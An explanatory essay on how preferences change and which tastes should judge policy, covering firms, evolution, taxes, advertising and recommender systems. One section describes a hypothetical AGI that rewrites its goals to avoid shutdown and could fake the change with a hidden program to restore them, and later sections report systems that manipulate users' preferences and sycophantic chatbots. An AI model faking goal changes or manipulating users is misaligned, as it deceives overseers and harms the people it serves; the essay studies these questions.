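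In the example of the two firms that choose quantities, a taste for output worth 0.02 per unit makes A produce too much, which costs it about 0.0001 in profit. B's reaction raises A's profit by about 0.0022, over twenty times as much.

The theorem does not determine which way the distortion should go. Heifetz and colleagues note that if a little kindness towards a rival raises a person's own payoff, a little spite lowers it. In the quantity market, a firm gains from spite. If only A disliked B's profit as strongly as it liked its own, A would produce 0.5 and earn 0.125, as it did with its taste for output. If both firms were that spiteful, each would produce 0.5, the price would fall to zero and neither would earn anything. In the price-setting market, a firm would gain from a little kindness, because it would be reluctant to undercut its rival.

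### When nobody can see the taste

All these gains come from other people's reactions, so they disappear if nobody can tell what the agent wants. If A secretly acquires the taste worth 1/4, B still produces 1/3, A produces 0.458, and A's profit falls from 0.111 to 0.095.

A earns even more by pretending to have the taste than by really having it. If B wrongly believes that A has the taste, B cuts its output to 0.25. A, which still wants only profit, then produces 0.375 and earns 0.141, compared with 0.125 if it really had the taste. B therefore has reason to doubt anything A says about its goals, and a bonus contract is convincing only if A can't secretly cancel it.

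*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) compares what happens when people who meet at random in pairs observe each other's preferences always, sometimes or never. If they never do, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. The two firms would then go back to 1/3 each, as if both wanted only profit.

When people always see each other's preferences and any preferences are possible, as Dekel and colleagues assume, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the pair more. In the example, two visible tastes for output left both firms worse off because the only tastes allowed were for more or less output. If any preferences were possible, newcomers could act like established firms when they met one, but each produce only 1/4 when they met each other. Each would then earn 0.125 from meeting another newcomer,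 instead of the 0.08 that established firms earn from meeting each other, so newcomers would spread.

When people can observe each other's preferences only sometimes or imperfectly, the outcome depends on how clearly they see them. Dekel and colleagues found that even a tiny chance of seeing an opponent's preferences perfectly can destabilize an inefficient equilibrium that would be stable if preferences were hidden. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if people get only a very vague signal, every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by doing something else, remains stable however often the signal arrives. Heifetz and colleagues give an intermediate example in which people observe preferences with some error and distorted goals still survive.

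### A machine that changes its goal to win trust

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström 2020) applies this reasoning to a machine with general intelligence that can rewrite its own goals. The machine wants only paperclips and expects its programmers to switch it off. They would not believe a promise to look after them, because they know the machine would break it once it was safe. So it changes its utility function to give half the weight to their wishes, since it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they switched it off. Miller and colleagues give three conditions for such a change. The machine must expect to do better by its present function, it must care how others treat it, and they must be able to observe the function at least partly. A machine that quickly became far more powerful than everyone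 else would have no reason to change.

Bargaining can also give the machine a reason to choose its tastes for their effect on others. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly couldn't bear to receive less than $80 would probably get $80. If both were like this, they would get nothing. A conscience that prevents the machine from lying isn't always an advantage either. Suppose the machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone (worth 10 to the machine), destroy a weak one (worth 0), and raid the fields if it can't tell which it faces (worth 7). If everyone knows that the machine can't lie, it will announce a strong castle, so the attacker will infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the machine gets 5 on average. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attacker learns nothing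 from what it says and raids the fields, so the machine gets 7.

Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They argue that a more intelligent machine would understand bargaining better, so its goal would come to depend on its intelligence. They reject only a strong version of the thesis, on which this holds in every environment, and accept that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment. They also say the cases could be read as exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals. That reading seems more natural, since the machine gives up its original goal because doing so helps achieve it.

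Miller and colleagues expect the most extreme changes where many equally capable machines compete for the means to survive and can't agree to limit the contest. The two firms stopped at a taste of 1/5 because going further would have cost them more than it gained. A machine on the edge of survival has no such stopping point because any rival that gave slightly more weight to being a good ally, or a dangerous enemy, would displace it. Miller and colleagues conclude that such machines would give up almost everything they originally wanted and might all end up with nearly the same goals.

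A series of changes can also defeat the goal that started it. Suppose the paperclip machine allies with one that wants thumbtacks, and they build trust by agreeing to value both equally. Then a powerful third machine, which likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first machine now hates paperclips, although each change was an improvement by the goal it had at the time. Ines similarly slid into an opera lover's outlook. The machine could have prevented this by including in the first change a rule against any later change that would make it worse off by its original goal.

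Like firm A, the machine would gain most by only seeming to change. It might really adopt the new goal but first hide a program that would later restore the old one. Other agents would expect such a trick and trust the change less. The changed machine would also have to look for the hidden program, because going back would be a disaster by the standards of its new goal.

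## Which tastes should judge a change of taste

Ines could judge the opera lectures by her present tastes or her later ones, and the decision was hers. A government that builds roads, runs schools or taxes cigarettes also changes what people want, but it has to decide for them whether the change does them good. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares testing a policy by preferences that the policy itself shapes to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

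### A town that comes to like what it gets

Suppose a town council can spend its budget on a road or on cycle paths. The residents are all alike, and they will get used to driving if the council builds the road or to cycling if it builds the paths.

| | Road | Cycle paths |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's taste | 10 | 4 |
| Cyclist's taste | 6 | 14 |

Whichever the council builds, residents will later be glad that it did. A survey taken five years afterwards would support either decision.

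John Harsanyi addressed this problem in his 1954 article "Welfare Economics of Variable Tastes". Samuel Bowles argued in 1998 that it extends well beyond single policies, because markets and other economic institutions affect people's values and personalities. An economist who ignores this may mispredict a new institution's effects and misjudge whether it is an improvement.

### Starting tastes and final tastes

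Suppose the residents are drivers now. The council should build the road if it goes by their initial tastes, since 10 is more than 4. Manipulating people can't help a policy pass this test, because the test uses the tastes they had before the policy.

But the test would also rule out much education. In 1974 Herbert Gintis used schooling as his main example of a policy that changes the preferences by which economists would normally judge it. A six-year-old may value a day of games at 10 and a day of reading at 3, but if she goes to school, she may value them at 5 and 20 as an adult. Judged by her initial tastes, every school day is a loss. Those tastes can still justify lessons that get her something she already wants, such as money later on, but not lessons that teach her to love books.

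Alternatively, the council could judge each policy by the taste it produces. The paths are then worth 14 and the road 10, so it builds the paths. But the problem of levels arises again, because adding 10 to both numbers in the driver's row would raise the road's value to 20, and the council would build the road instead.

Final tastes would be a poor standard even if we could measure the levels. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined that someone offers to addict you to a drug. Every morning you will wake with a very strong desire for an injection, which is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, and you will always have a free supply. Suppose satisfying this desire counts for 5 units. Building the road and addicting everyone then scores 15 by final tastes, which beats the cycle paths, but most people would see no reason to accept the drug. Any policy that makes people want something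 cheap and then provides it raises its score in the same way.

### Changes that nobody would reject

A more cautious council might make a change only if people would approve of it under both their old and new tastes. Drivers object to replacing the road with paths, and cyclists object to the reverse, so the council leaves things as they are. This rule protects people from the drug, but it favours whatever the town already has.

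It is still useful in some cases. Suppose the council could also add cycle lanes to the road, and people who live with the lanes acquire a mixed taste.

| | Road | Road with cycle lanes | Cycle paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's taste | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Mixed taste | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Cyclist's taste | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Drivers would welcome the lanes and would still be glad of them once their tastes had changed.

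Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a general criterion of this kind, under which one option is better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available. The road with lanes therefore beats the plain road, because nobody with any of the three tastes would choose the plain road over it. The criterion doesn't rank the cycle paths against either of the other options, because drivers would reject the paths and cyclists would choose them.

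Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion never ranks options in a circle. It also never overrules a choice that people make consistently. But it often gives no answer when tastes change, because earlier and later choices then conflict. When someone is time-inconsistent, for example, observers can't tell from the choices alone which one should count. Some trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, and others trust the later one because the person then feels what is at stake.

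Economists can answer more questions by discarding some choices, such as those people made while confused or manipulated. The paths would come out best if the council ignored all of drivers' choices, and worst if it counted only those. The result therefore depends on the reasons for discarding choices, which have to come from outside the choices themselves.

Bernheim and Rangel make hunger part of the description of a meal because it affects how the meal feels, but they don't treat the time of choosing this way. If we treated tastes like hunger, the road for a driver and the road for a cyclist would be different options. The council would then know what to give drivers and what to give cyclists, but still not which of the two groups it should create.

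### Improving step by step

Von Weizsäcker looks for an answer in the steps from one option to the other. Drivers would refuse the cycle paths if the council offered them today. But they would welcome the lanes, 11 against 10, and once they had the mixed taste they would welcome the paths, 13 against 12. As cyclists they would refuse to go back to the lanes or the road. People can therefore get from the road to the paths by steps they approve of at the time, but not back, and he argues that the paths are better in this sense.

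This method would fail if such steps could lead people back to where they started. Otto can live in either of two flats and always prefers the one he isn't living in. He pays $100 to move, then pays another $100 to move back. He approves of each move when he makes it, but he ends up in his old flat with $200 less. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) calls tastes like Otto's anti-adaptive.

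Adaptive tastes lean towards whatever a person already has. If someone living in Berlin would rather live in Paris, and her tastes are adaptive, she will still prefer Paris after moving there. Von Weizsäcker's main result is that, under some further conditions, people with adaptive tastes never return to where they started through a series of changes that they approve of at each step.

A simple version of the proof assumes that we can choose utility numbers so that each option scores highest with the people used to it. The town's table has this property. The road scores 10 with drivers, the lanes score 12 with people used to lanes, and the paths score 14 with people used to paths. Each scores less with everyone else.

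1. People take a step only if they prefer the new option by their present tastes. Drivers accept the lanes because 11 is more than 10.
2. As they get used to the new option, its score rises or stays the same. The lanes go from 11 to 12.
3. The next step raises the score again, to 13, and getting used to the paths raises it to 14.
4. A return to the road would bring the score back to 10, which is impossible if it rises at every step.

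The numbers don't have to measure how happy anyone is. It is enough that some numbering of this kind exists.

Adaptive tastes alone don't guarantee one. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three options, listed here from best to worst.

| Used to | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

Whenever this person prefers something new, she still prefers it after she gets it, yet she moves from A to B to C and back to A. His general theorem rules out such cycles by assuming that people choose among bundles of divisible goods, always want more of each good, and have tastes that vary smoothly. It also assumes that the indifference curves of two different tastes, which join bundles a person likes equally, cross at most once. He also proves a converse, that if there are no cycles and what people eventually buy on a given budget doesn't depend on their initial tastes, then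 their tastes must be adaptive. One fixed function, which he calls a quasi-utility function, then describes which bundles people can reach from which others.

Von Weizsäcker needs one more assumption to treat this function as a measure of welfare. His "Improvement Axiom" says that people who know their tastes will change still prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are. He considers this a weak assumption, but it does not hold for some people in the earlier examples. Lena would not have taken up jogging if she had foreseen that it would lead to marathons. Paul preferred each increase in his restaurant bill, and his tastes are adaptive, so the quasi-utility function ranks his final $133 a month above $100, although he would be better off at $100. Pollak had warned more generally in 1978 that a function that reproduces what people buy after their habits have settled need not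 measure their welfare.

Many economists had doubted that progress could have a consistent meaning when tastes change along the way. The result shows that it can, but not that people who get used to something are better off for having it.

### Asking people which tastes they want

The council could also ask residents whether they would rather be drivers or cyclists. If these extended preferences stayed fixed, they would settle which tastes to use, but Broome's example of the academic suggests that they may change along with people's tastes.

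A weaker version uses only what people think of their tastes at one time. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it, which he called a second-order desire. A driver may enjoy driving and wish he enjoyed cycling. If so, the council could build the paths and still respect his present tastes, since they include that wish. The economist David George argued that markets serve such wishes badly, because many firms profit from selling cigarettes to people who wish they didn't want them, while few profit from removing the desire.

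Second-order preferences separate Parfit's drug from education better than the other standards do. Few people want to want the injection, while many want to love books or music before they do. Second-order preferences work less well for the six-year-old, who may have no opinion about what she should come to love. They are also open to influence. A cult member, for example, may be glad to be one, as an opera lover probably is.

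Tyler Cowen argued in a 1993 article that "preference sovereignty", the principle that people's own preferences should determine what counts as good for them, is incomplete. Someone has to decide which preferences it covers, and basing that decision on people's preferences would be circular.

Even a direct choice between two lives may not show which would make a person better off. In Bernheim (2008), *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a man dividing money between himself and a partner splits it equally because he would feel guilty if he kept it all. He might be happiest if somebody else imposed the unequal split, so that he got the money without the guilt. Asking him whether he wants it imposed wouldn't reveal this, because he would feel guilty about saying yes. Similarly, a driver might vote to become a cyclist from a sense of duty and enjoy life less afterwards.

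### Happiness and opportunity

Measures of happiness put drivers and cyclists on a single scale, which appears to avoid these problems, but only if both groups use the scale in the same way. Suppose towns with roads report an average of 7.1 out of 10 and otherwise similar towns with paths report 7.4. The council would build the paths, but people who get used to comfort may come to give a 7 to a life they would once have called an 8, which would make the averages misleading. Bernheim thinks attempts to measure well-being directly face serious conceptual difficulties. Judged by happiness, Parfit's injections would rightly count for nothing because they bring no pleasure, but a drug that simply made everyone cheerful would count as an improvement. Broome's academic wants to add to knowledge whether or not it makes him happy, so he has reason to object to being judged by happiness at all.

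Robert Sugden proposed in 2004 that economists stop asking how well preferences are satisfied and look at what people can choose. By his opportunity criterion, a person is better off with more options, whatever her tastes are now or will be later. The criterion therefore favors adding cycle lanes to a road if people could then both drive and cycle. It doesn't rank a plain road against cycle paths, since each offers something the other lacks.

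Sugden has in mind a person who accepts all her choices, past and future, as her own, even when they conflict, and who therefore has no reason to want fewer options. Theo has a reason to want fewer, as he would pay for a treatment that stops him smoking for life, but the opportunity criterion counts his treatment as a loss. The criterion counts no loss when an advertiser changes what people want but leaves their options alone.

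### What a pack of cigarettes should cost

The choice of standard can change the recommended tax severalfold. In the theory of rational addiction, a smoker has already weighed the harm to herself, so the government should tax only the harm she does to others. Gruber and Köszegi report a widely cited estimate of that harm, about 33 cents a pack. Other studies added 19 to 70 cents for second-hand smoke and 42 to 72 cents for the effects of low birth weight. The average American cigarette tax around 2000 was 65 cents a pack.

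Gruber and Köszegi compare these sums with the harm smokers do to themselves. Smokers die about six years early on average, a loss of $30.45 a pack at the values economists put on a year of life, not counting illness before death. A present-biased smoker gives this harm too little weight by her own long-run standard. If she counts everything after the current month at 90 percent of its value (φ = 0.9), she leaves out about $3.05 a pack.

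The best tax is lower than $3.05, because a smoker who knows her weakness already smokes a little less in order to restrain her later selves. With a monthly β of 1, their formula is

tax = $3.05 × [1 − (1 − d)(1 + r)] / [1 − (1 − d)(1 + (1 − φ)r)]

where d is the monthly depreciation of her stock of past smoking and r is the extra smoking that one more unit of stock causes. If d is 0.6 and r is 0.7, the tax is $1.70. Across the values they consider, it runs from $0.33 to $2.89, but the lowest figure implies that smokers take far longer to adjust to a price rise than they really do. Gruber and Köszegi conclude that present bias justifies a tax of at least about $1 a pack, on top of any tax for harm to others.

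Gruber and Köszegi judge the tax by the smoker's long-run preferences, which give next month and the month after equal weight. She would use the same preferences if she voted today on a tax that starts tomorrow. One could object that her preferences when she lights up should count too. Gruber and Köszegi reply that if the government used her preferences on the day the tax starts, the best tax would be lower, but not by much unless her bias is severe. They add that a small tax, with the revenue handed back, makes her better off by her own preferences at every date. Smoking slightly less this month makes her almost no worse off, since she was close to indifferent about her last cigarette, and she gains from smoking less in all later months. So she would accept some tax at every date, though the size she prefers would vary.

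This agreement depends on her tastes being the same every month, apart from the extra weight she puts on the present. If Theo comes to value a lifetime of smoking, as Hammond supposes, the older Theo has no such reason to welcome the tax.

### Advertisers, governments and other outsiders

If Galbraith was right, advertisers change people's tastes for profit. In 1978 Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman showed that the verdict on their advertising often doesn't depend entirely on whether we judge it by the old tastes or the new.

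Suppose a firm with no production costs sells 10 − p units at a price of p dollars. It charges $5, sells 5 units and earns $25. An advertising campaign that costs $10 would make buyers value every unit at $2 more. The firm would then charge $6, sell 6 units and earn $36, so the campaign would raise its profit by $1. The table shows the total value of the units to buyers.

| | 5 units | 6 units | Gain |
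|---|---|---|---|
| By the old tastes | $37.50 | $42 | $4.50 |
| By the new tastes | $47.50 | $54 | $6.50 |

Both gains are smaller than the campaign's $10 cost, so the campaign is wasteful by either standard. The firm still runs it because $5 of the extra revenue comes from charging more for the five units it would have sold anyway. If the campaign had cost $5, people would approve of it by their new tastes but not by their old ones. An economist who compared $54 with $37.50 would find a gain of $16.50, but most of that comes from the higher numbers in the new utility function.

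Von Weizsäcker argues that people with adaptive tastes resist change, so a majority of drivers will vote against the cycle paths even though they would come to prefer them. He thinks this biases democratic decisions towards stagnation. A private firm doesn't need a majority in advance, so it can bring out a product that most people say they don't want and let them get used to it. He counts this as an advantage of markets, provided that customers later choose the product over what they had before, a condition that an addictive drug would also meet.

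An outsider can also influence people whose tastes never change, by controlling what they learn about their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) models a consumer who is unsure what she likes and learns from experience, while a provider chooses what to offer her. If a streaming service shows her only slow French films, she can't tell whether she dislikes French films or slow ones, and she may go on avoiding films she would love. Here there is no dispute over which tastes should count, because she has only one set and would like to know what it is.

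### Systems that learn to change what people want

A recommender system chooses what to show someone next, and designers often train it to collect as many clicks as possible over time. If some tastes lead to more clicks than others, the system can get more clicks by changing people's tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using a model in which the system's actions can change a person's "reward function", the rule by which she scores those actions.

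Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. Bob now scores each video at −100, but once he believes the theories he scores each at 100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, three videos in a row total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system shows them. The town had the same problem, with a council in place of the system. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to it.

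| Tastes that judge each step | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at the time | Shown the videos | Rewards changing him if it pays off later |
| Those he ends up with | Shown the videos | Rewards any influence that he later approves of |
| Those he starts with | Left alone | Locks in a Bob who starts as a believer |
| Those he would have had without the system | Left alone | No credit for helping him to improve on them |
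| Those he has at the time, but the system may not change them | Left alone | Often allows almost nothing |
| Those he has at the time, looking only one step ahead | Left alone | Favours clickbait |
| One set that the designers pick | Depends on the set | Somebody has to pick it |
| All of them, each compared with doing nothing | Left alone | Often allows nothing at all |

Judging by initial tastes doesn't always protect people from change, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate it once he became one. A system that serves his initial tastes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

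They also point out that the scores alone don't determine which influence is acceptable. If Bob's scores stayed the same but the system were teaching him something worthwhile that he resisted at first, many people would want it to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between systems that do very little and systems whose makers decide which influence is legitimate.

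Some common training methods already involve a choice about which tastes to judge by. Designers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished responses, which Carroll and colleagues liken to judging by final tastes. Training this way rewards a chatbot for flattering people into a good rating.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that assistants shift what people want. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems over three weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral chatbot, a challenging chatbot or no chatbot. Those with the agreeable chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less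 time with other people.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots briefly, and 54.6 percent said they would most like to keep talking to the agreeable one. The agreeable chatbot therefore does better when judged by people's choices and worse when judged by their reported satisfaction. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the people who chose had not yet had three weeks to feel it.

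People's preferences can also move towards something they didn't ask for. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a person or a chatbot, before the researchers assigned them one at random. People rated the chatbot above a human listener only if they had asked for it. But talking to it made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations moved preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

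This would fit von Weizsäcker's account, in which tastes lean towards what people already have. But the participants may instead have learned that chatbots are better listeners than they had thought. In that case, their tastes stayed the same and their later choice was better informed.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people gave more priority to personal values just after using a language model as a thinking partner, although the conversation named no values, and that the effect had faded by the next task. Such a brief shift can still matter if the person makes a lasting decision during it. Bernheim and Rangel's approach would suit this case, since the recent conversation is a condition under which the person chooses, and gives little information about how the results will feel later.

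Several recent papers therefore make the decision to follow a changed preference depend on how it changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments, which often differ from one session to the next. The system should follow someone's later answers if they reflect more careful thought, but it may do better to keep to the earlier ones if she has stopped considering all the information. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want designers to regulate how a person's preferences develop over time, so that she endorses the changes on reflection and the system has limited ability to manipulate her.

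Endorsement on reflection is a second-order preference, and whether a person gives it can depend on when the designers ask. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for fast food. The assistant finds that it can satisfy her more by soothing her worries about her health. Alice ends up eating badly, feels content, and approves of how the assistant changed her. She would have been horrified if the designers had asked her about this change at the start.
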